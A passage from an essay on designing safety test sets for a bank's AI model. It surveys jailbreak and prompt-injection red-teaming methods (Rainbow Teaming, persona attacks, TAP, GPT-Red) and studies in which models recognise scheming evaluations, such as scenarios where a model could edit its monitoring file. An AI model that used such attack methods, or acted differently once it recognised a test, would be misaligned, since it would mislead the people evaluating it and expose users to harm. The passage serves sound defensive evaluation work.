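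The method is more useful when the sample comes from real use. Li, Hays and colleagues contrast software testing, which usually aims to cover the possible inputs and outputs evenly, with AI development, where the developer wants to cover what users will do. They treat each kind of failure as a species and bound the chance that the next session contains a failure of a kind not yet seen. The bound stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary confidence limit, repeated checking would make it too easy to stop on a lucky run of sessions.

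One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model and a clustering program had found 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 correctly labelled sessions to show that fewer than 10 per cent of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. A version that used a cheaper, imperfect judge for most labels needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. Both versions need many sessions to give a modest assurance, and a bank launching its first assistant has no such sessions.

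### Reusing the same scenarios

Once the bank has a good set of scenarios, it will want to run them on every new model, and models may come to recognise them. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an experiment with a published set of tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a typical scenario, a model working for a company reads a memo showing that the managers want something different from its instructions, and finds that it could edit the file that controls its monitoring.

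When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet how likely these prompts were to be tests, it gave probabilities of 0.9 to 0.98. For the researchers' own real prompts, it mostly gave 0.1 to 0.35. Its reasons were largely features of the template. It cited a contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions for 97 per cent of the scenarios, explicit threats to the AI for 89 per cent and references to monitoring for 83 per cent.

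Changing the details did not remove these features. The researchers had the model rewrite the prompts to address its own objections, and the probabilities stayed at 0.9 or above, even after several rounds had changed the scenarios so much that they barely worked as tests. Longer prompts, a less formal style and softer dilemmas together lowered the probabilities to between 0.80 and 0.90. If a model recognizes a template as a test, it therefore recognizes nearly all the variants too, and it may treat all 500 prompts that a tester makes from that template as tests.

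These results have several weaknesses. Asking a model whether a prompt is a test suggests that it might be, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Commenters on the post also suggested that the model may label any serious moral dilemma a test, without having memorized that particular one. The best evidence of memorization is an example from one of these comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a harmless question about how to stab a balloon and correctly identified its source as XSTest, a published set of safe questions that sound dangerous. One example is not enough to estimate how common this is.

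Developers may also train a model on prompts like those in the test, but there is very little direct evidence on whether this lowers failures in other scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment on prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a model instructions. Training a model on generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. This fits Yun and colleagues' earlier finding that training against a narrow set of attacks left a model open to others, but neither experiment involved realistic deployment scenarios.

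Replacing prompts regularly is one way to keep models from becoming familiar with them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) argue for a "renewable" benchmark that developers can rebuild with little effort once models have seen it or stopped failing on it. They start with HarmBench's 200 standard requests and run existing attack methods against four small models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then keep 500 that worked on many of the small models and use that same set to test every model they want to compare. This avoids a problem with ordinary automated red teaming, which often writes new attacks for each target, so a difference in failure rates may come from the attacks rather than the models.

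The selected prompts succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on average against ten other models, compared with 53.1 per cent for a random selection from the pool and 18.4 per cent for HarmBench's own requests. When the researchers built a new set that shared no prompts with the first, 41 of the 45 pairs of models ranked in the same order, which is good evidence that a replacement set can continue a comparison begun with the original.

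The experiment does not show that renewal solves the problem of familiarity. The ten models existed before the benchmark did, so none could have learned the first set, and a model that had learned it might still do well on the second. Both sets also start from the same 200 requests. Renewal changes how a prompt asks for something harmful, but a bank that rebuilt its set from Daniel Marsh in this way would still get conversations about relatives in emergencies. Coverage also depends on how the prompts are selected. The set with the highest success rate covered only 77.5 per cent of the original requests, while a method that first took one prompt for each request covered all of them and still succeeded 80.3 per cent of the time. The researchers say their benchmark does not replace red teaming.

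The bank could use old and new prompts together. If a new assistant fails on 2 per cent of the old prompts and 9 per cent of new ones written for the same scenarios, its familiarity with the old prompts is a likely reason, provided that earlier assistants found the two sets about equally hard.

### When repetition is useful

Some tests need the same scenario many times. To find out whether one feature of a situation affects the assistant, the tester has to change that feature and keep everything else the same. The control for the Colin Tranter prompt works only because it repeats the scenario, with identical messages and a different account record.

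*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this approach to scaffolds, the code that passes a model its instructions and handles its replies. It tested six models on the same safety benchmarks, both directly and through several kinds of scaffold. With a simple scaffold that splits a job into parts and then combines the results, the models failed about one extra time for every 14 cases. If each scaffold had received its own prompts, some of that difference might have come from the prompts.

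Comparing two models is easier for the same reason. Suppose one model fails on 50 of 500 prompts and another on 35, a difference of 3 percentage points. If they answered separate sets of prompts, the margin on the difference is ±3.5 points, so it could be chance. If they answered the same prompts and both failed on 30, the first model failed alone on 20 and the second alone on 5. The margin falls to ±1.9 points, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever possible, since prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The tester still has to group the differences by template, because all 20 prompts that only the first model failed could come from one scenario.

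Rare failures are another reason to repeat prompts. Suppose that 50,000 former joint holders a year ask the bank's assistant about an account, and that it wrongly answers 1 in 1,000. That makes about 50 leaks a year, but a tester who tries 90 such prompts once each has a 91 per cent chance of seeing none. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers collected 9,000 replies from each model to the same 90 prompts. They argue that models with similar benchmark scores can have failure rates different enough to change the expected number of incidents tenfold.

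The right number of repeats depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95 per cent. Three replies may be enough to classify a prompt as usually safe. But a prompt that leaks data in one reply out of 20 also counts as usually safe, and the bank would want to know about the leak.

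Repeating each prompt makes the overall failure rate more precise only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in a model's replies but not the differences between prompts. In Miller's example, where the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, two replies per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester also has to count every reply, because counting only the worst one for each prompt makes the failure rate rise with the number of repeats.

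Finally, the bank should keep every prompt that has exposed a real failure and run it again after each change to the assistant. Software developers call this a regression test. It checks whether an old fault has come back, so the prompts need not be representative, as long as nobody reports the results as the assistant's failure rate in use. A template helps here because the tester can change the names, dates and payments each time. If the assistant passes the original Colin prompt but fails the altered versions, it has probably learned the wording and still has the fault.

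## Generating a wider range of scenarios

A tester who asks a language model for "more varied prompts" still leaves the situations up to the model, which will mostly repeat the ones it already tends to produce. A more reliable method is for the tester to choose the situation first and have the model write only the messages and records that go with it.

### A grid of situations

The bank's tester could start from a grid with these values:

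| Requester | Pretext | Channel | Assistant's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Emergency | Public chat | Account look-up |
| Supposed colleague | Routine check | Chat after logging in | Look-up and transfers |
| Former joint holder | Disputed payment | Phone line | Look-up and address changes |
| Debt collector | Form to complete | Uploaded letter | Look-up and card cancellation |
| Solicitor | Legal deadline | | |
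| Executor | | | |

Taking one value from each column gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480 scenarios. One of them is Colin Tranter's, in which a former joint holder with a disputed payment uses the public chat to reach an assistant that can look up accounts.

A model can write 480 prompts quickly, but a reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each, as the annotators for Jia and colleagues did, needs six hours to check them. Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, takes far fewer prompts because it only requires every pair of values from different columns to appear together in at least one prompt. The grid has 134 such pairs. Thirty of them combine a requester with a pretext, and each prompt can contain only one of those 30 pairs, so the tester needs at least 30 prompts. Thirty are enough if the tester spreads the channels and tools carefully.

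Suppose the assistant is careless with former joint holders who phone. Every pairwise set contains at least one such call. If the assistant is careless only when a former joint holder phones about a legal deadline, the set will probably miss the problem, because it contains just 30 of the 120 combinations of requester, pretext and channel. Even when the set includes the relevant pair, an assistant that fails in a fifth of such cases has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single prompt. The tester can use the 30 prompts to find possible weaknesses, but needs many more prompts for each one to estimate a failure rate.

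Some combinations make no sense. An executor handles the estate of a customer who has died, so the customer cannot be in hospital. Excluding the pair "executor" and "emergency" removes 16 of the 480 scenarios and lowers the minimum number needed to cover every pair to 29. Judging the 134 pairs takes about 100 minutes at the same pace, but it misses some combinations that are absurd only when three values occur together.

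The tester should cross out unwanted pairs before building the set, because deleting a prompt afterwards can remove the only test of another pair. Each executor appears in five of the 30 prompts, and if the emergency prompt is the only one in which an executor phones, deleting it leaves the bank with no test of an executor phoning.

A more serious problem is that a reviewer may cross out something a fraudster would try. For example, a fraudster who has taken over a customer's account and poses as staff would appear as a bank employee asking for a record through a customer's login, a pair the reviewer might reject as absurd. Crossing out this pair would remove 20 scenarios. The tester should keep a list of the crossed-out combinations, with reasons, and test a few of them anyway.

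The generator may also stray from the grid. If the grid specifies a debt collector who has a form to complete, for example, the generator may add a sick relative and an approaching deadline. The tester should therefore still label the finished prompts.

### Searching for a failure in every cell

Many of the prompts in a grid will be too weak to expose a failure. Quality-diversity search looks for the most effective prompt in each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) introduced it to red teaming in *Rainbow Teaming*, where they adapted an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. With the bank's requesters and pretexts as the two axes, it would work like this:

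1. The tester sets up an archive, a table with one cell for each of the 30 combinations, and fills it with starting prompts. Daniel Marsh's prompt goes under "relative" and "emergency".
2. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, say Daniel's prompt, and a different cell to aim for, say "debt collector" and "disputed payment". It favours cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. A language model mutates the parent, rewriting it once for the new requester and once for the new pretext. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
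4. The assistant answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. The prompt that drew the worse answer keeps the cell, and the program returns to step 2.

Samvelyan and colleagues used an archive of 100 cells. After 2,000 rounds against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, about 92 per cent of the archived prompts drew an unsafe reply. This is much weaker evidence that the models are unsafe than an ordinary failure rate of 92 per cent would be, because each cell holds the most successful of about 20 attempts.

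Borrowing prompts from other cells worked better than writing every prompt from scratch or rewriting prompts only within their own cell. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a model gets wrong, the borrowing method filled 97 per cent of the cells, compared with 90 per cent for the version that started from scratch.

Borrowing can also reduce variety, since a very effective prompt may fit several cells with little change. Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the share of successful prompts from 92 to 99 per cent, but it also raised Self-BLEU, the measure of shared wording, from 0.42 to 0.79. The check compares only wording, so it would discard Joan the solicitor's message as a copy of Daniel's, even though the two belong in different cells.

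Prompts in the archive are only sure to differ along its axes. In the main experiments, these were ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspelling. Neither axis describes a product, a set of records or the tools that the model can use, so a full archive may consist of 100 bare questions to a chatbot. Prompt length, one axis of the cybersecurity archive, doesn't describe these details either. If the bank chose harm and style as its axes, every cell could contain a prompt about a relative in an emergency.

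The program also files each prompt under the cell it was written for, without a classifier to confirm that it belongs there, because Samvelyan and colleagues reasoned that a classifier might make mistakes. One of their two judges partially checks one axis, since it counts a reply as unsafe only if the reply fits the cell's harm category.

A model may do well on held-out prompts and still fail on many new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 on 1,200 prompts from 12 archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The failure rate on those 300 prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. When the researchers ran a new search against the trained model, 39 per cent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The held-out prompts came from separate runs, but those runs had searched for faults in the model as it was before this training.

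*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes the archive so that each cell keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, instead of only the best one. Against Ministral 8B, this produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for the older method. The paper reports the same diversity score for both, 0.84, but the RainbowPlus score was calculated on a version that keeps one prompt per cell, because Self-BLEU takes too long to compute on thousands of prompts. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the hundred or so prompts in each cell repeat one another.

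The failure rates need similar care because Rainbow Teaming did unusually badly in this comparison. On one collection of starting prompts, 87 per cent of the full RainbowPlus set succeeded against Ministral, compared with 96 per cent for the version with one prompt per cell and 54 per cent for Rainbow Teaming. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Rainbow Teaming reached 36 to 47 per cent, whereas the original paper reported about 92 per cent against the closely related Llama 3 8B. Dang and colleagues ran half as many rounds and used a much smaller model to rewrite the prompts, which may explain part of the gap. They also list having to define the axes by hand as a limitation, though this may be an advantage for a bank, since somebody who knows the product has to decide which situations matter.

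### Personas

A tester can also vary prompts by giving the generator a persona to write as. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim et al., 2025) added this step to RainbowPlus. It used four personas written by hand: a political strategist and a historical revisionist to represent expert red-teamers, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor to represent ordinary users. In other runs, a model invented a persona to suit each prompt, and a judge kept it if it fitted at least as well as the current one. GPT-4o was the writer, the judge and the target. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha et al., 2026) extended the experiment to six targets, including GPT-4o.

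In this table, diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words.

| Persona | Failure rate, GPT-4o (2025) | Diversity | Failure rate, six models (2026) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
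| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

A single expert persona makes the prompts more effective but also more alike, because they all reflect one person's concerns. Inventing a new expert for each prompt keeps most of the increase in failure rate without reducing diversity. Personas of ordinary users had weaker results. The two hand-written ones seemed to help slightly against GPT-4o, but across six models they did slightly worse than no persona. The yoga instructor persona lowered diversity in one study and raised it in the other, so any single persona's effect on diversity looks unstable.

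Deng and colleagues suggest that details such as age, job and family mainly add diversity, while a stated motive mainly raises the failure rate. They call this preliminary. It is a reasonable guess, but the experts and the ordinary users differed in many ways at once, and nobody has yet varied one detail at a time.

These personas mostly change a prompt's voice and motive, and they probably don't change the situation much. The diversity score counts words, so a mother's prompt about something "homemade" and a strategist's about a "narrative" look different even if both ask for the same thing. The instructions in the 2025 study also limit each prompt to one line, which leaves no room for account records, tools or an earlier conversation.

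In the bank example, a persona helps to widen the set of scenarios when it includes the requester's relation to the account, what they know and what they want. Making Daniel a former joint holder, and changing the account record to match, would give the assistant a new decision to make, while making him a yoga instructor would not.

Personas may also misrepresent the people they describe. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their personas can be stereotyped, and in the earlier one they warn that the method does not realistically imitate what people with these backgrounds would do. When 11 practitioners tried an interactive version, one said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider talking about a group. The participants who wrote the most personas tended to have the fewest successful attacks, and those who put more effort into editing the prompts tended to have more,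 though 11 people are too few to settle the matter.

Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, used personas in a different search, which they built on TAP. In TAP, an attacker model proposes variations of a prompt, an evaluator scores the target's replies, and the best prompts go on to the next round. They ran six of these searches in parallel. Each had its own persona, two suggested tactics, and a version of the harmful goal restated to fit that person's life. They tested 50 goals from AdvBench on GPT-OSS 120B.

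With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the search found a successful prompt for 97.3 per cent of goals, up from 57.7 per cent. Successful prompts per goal rose from 0.72 to 2.98, while queries to the target rose from 56 to 90. The search therefore needed about 30 queries per successful prompt instead of 78. With the smaller Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker, however, that figure rose from about 35 to 85.

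Most of the increase in success rate came from the list of tactics rather than the personas. Giving TAP the list alone raised the rate by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 points for the full method. The personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts, and some of that increase probably came from running six searches instead of one.

Morasso and colleagues also describe the prompts as two to six times more diverse, but this figure matches the increase in the number of successful prompts, and variety does not necessarily grow in proportion to number. They report average similarities in meaning of 0.62 to 0.67 between prompts for the same goal and compare these with a limit of 0.75 from earlier work. A better comparison would be with TAP's prompts, measured in the same way. They do show that the successful prompts used a more even mix of tactics than TAP's, though the method had assigned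 those tactics.

### Diversity and validity in a trained attacker

In *GPT-Red*, published in July, an OpenAI team (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker on a much larger scale. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, the kind of attack in the bank's uploaded letter. The team wanted it to work against unfamiliar models and products, to produce different attacks even for the same goal, and to stay within what a real attacker could do.

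The training turns ordinary tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models, such as browsing, reading email and writing code, into tests. The attacker may change only a limited part of what the target reads, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. Programs and judge models check each attack, and an invalid attack earns no reward. When the attacker plays a user, the checks also reject conversations that would be implausible for a real user. This addresses a weakness of training attackers only for success, which does not reward them for staying believable. The team judged the checks highly effective after inspecting results by hand, but gives no error rate.

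The researchers trained GPT-Red against many target models at once to keep its attacks varied. In early trials with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several targets that had different strengths, it had to find the weaknesses of each. The targets also learned to resist during training, so old attacks stopped earning rewards, much as in Active Attacks.

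Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not work on them, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. However, an attack can suit one model better than another without describing a new situation. The researchers judge variety within a single task from their own reading of the attacks and report no measurement of it.

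The results on effectiveness are stronger. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, which were not part of its training, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the contest except one that the scoring had wrongly counted as a success, but the contestants had not been able to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

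Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Most of the variety in situations comes from the tasks the researchers supplied. An attacker like GPT-Red could write many versions of the letter to the bank, but it would not introduce the former joint holder unless someone had built a task that included a customer like Colin.

### Replacing near-copies

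Even a carefully generated set of prompts will contain some near-copies, which the tester can delete or replace. Deleting them takes less work. Morasso and colleagues tried dropping any new prompt that was too similar to another during the search. This reduced the number of queries by about a third to a half, depending on the attacker, but it also reduced the number of successful prompts per goal, from 2.98 to 2.15 with Llama. With Granite 3.3 8B, the share of goals with a success fell from 98.7 to 87.3 per cent. They warn that dropping similar prompts narrows the search.

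Deletion also adds no prompts for the rare scenarios. Suppose the bank has 500 prompts in the sharpened proportions: 375 about relatives, 90 about supposed colleagues, 20 about former joint holders, 10 about debt collectors and 5 involving uploaded letters. Deleting prompts until every scenario has the same number would leave only 25 in total. If the tester instead replaces 275 of the prompts about relatives with prompts from the other four scenarios, each scenario can have 100. The effective number of scenarios then rises from 1.7 to 5, and the set still has 500 prompts.

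When asking for a replacement prompt, the tester has to name the missing scenario, such as an uploaded letter. If the tester only asks for "another prompt", getting one with an uploaded letter will take an average of 100 requests. The tester can ask for several prompts for the same named scenario at once, as in Verbalized Sampling.

A fixed quota of different cases has the same effect as replacing duplicates, because a builder who finds two copies has to supply another case to reach the quota. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) set such a quota in *UniSAFE* for a test of models that handle both text and images. They collected 20 unique "triggers" for each of 36 subcategories of harm. A trigger is the smallest concrete element that makes a request break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro then built each trigger into a description of an ordinary-looking request, and human experts filtered the results.

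The quota applies to the triggers, and later steps multiply them. The 36 subcategories have 720 triggers in total, which led to 2,007 descriptions. Lee and colleagues then turned each description into three or four versions, with different combinations of text and images, to find out how the form of a request affects the same model. This produced 6,802 test cases. The set works well for that comparison, but a tester estimating a failure rate from it should group the versions of each description rather than treat all 6,802 cases as independent.

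### Reporting results by scenario

If the bank publishes only one overall failure rate, readers cannot tell which situations it covers or correct their proportions. A table of failure rates by scenario lets them do both. The figures below are invented and use the balanced set of 500 prompts and the failure rates from the earlier example. The intervals assume that prompts within a scenario are independent.

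| Scenario | Prompts | Failures | 95% interval | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in a family emergency | 100 | 1 | 0–5% | 50% |
| Supposed colleague at the bank | 100 | 2 | 0–7% | 10% |
| Former joint account holder | 100 | 10 | 5–18% | 25% |
| Debt collector | 100 | 20 | 13–29% | 10% |
| Uploaded letter with hidden instructions | 100 | 30 | 21–40% | 5% |

The weighted failure rate is again 6.7 per cent, with a margin of ±2.0 points. The original, unbalanced set had a margin of ±4.6 points with the same number of prompts, so the replacements made the estimate more than twice as precise.

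The bank should also publish its labelling rules and the number of templates in each scenario, so that readers can allow for the design effect.

The source of the weights matters as much as their values, because shares that the bank counted in a random sample of last month's chats are more reliable than shares that its fraud team guessed. If letters actually made up 10 per cent of requests and relatives 45 per cent, the overall rate would be about 8 per cent. A reader with better figures can use the table to do this calculation without running the test again.

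The report should explain how the prompts were chosen, because the success rate of a search like Rainbow Teaming can't be reweighted into the failure rate that customers experience. It should also include the prompts that produced no failures. Deng and colleagues recommend listing the personas that elicited no harm along with those that did, so that readers see which groups of users the test covered rather than a ranking of identities by how well they work as attackers.

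Finally, the bank should list the gaps it knows about in enough detail for someone to act on them. For example, it might record that the set contains no phone calls because the bank could not simulate them, that the generator refused to write 60 of the 100 prompts requested about impostors, and that reviewers crossed out every case of a supposed colleague writing through a customer's login.
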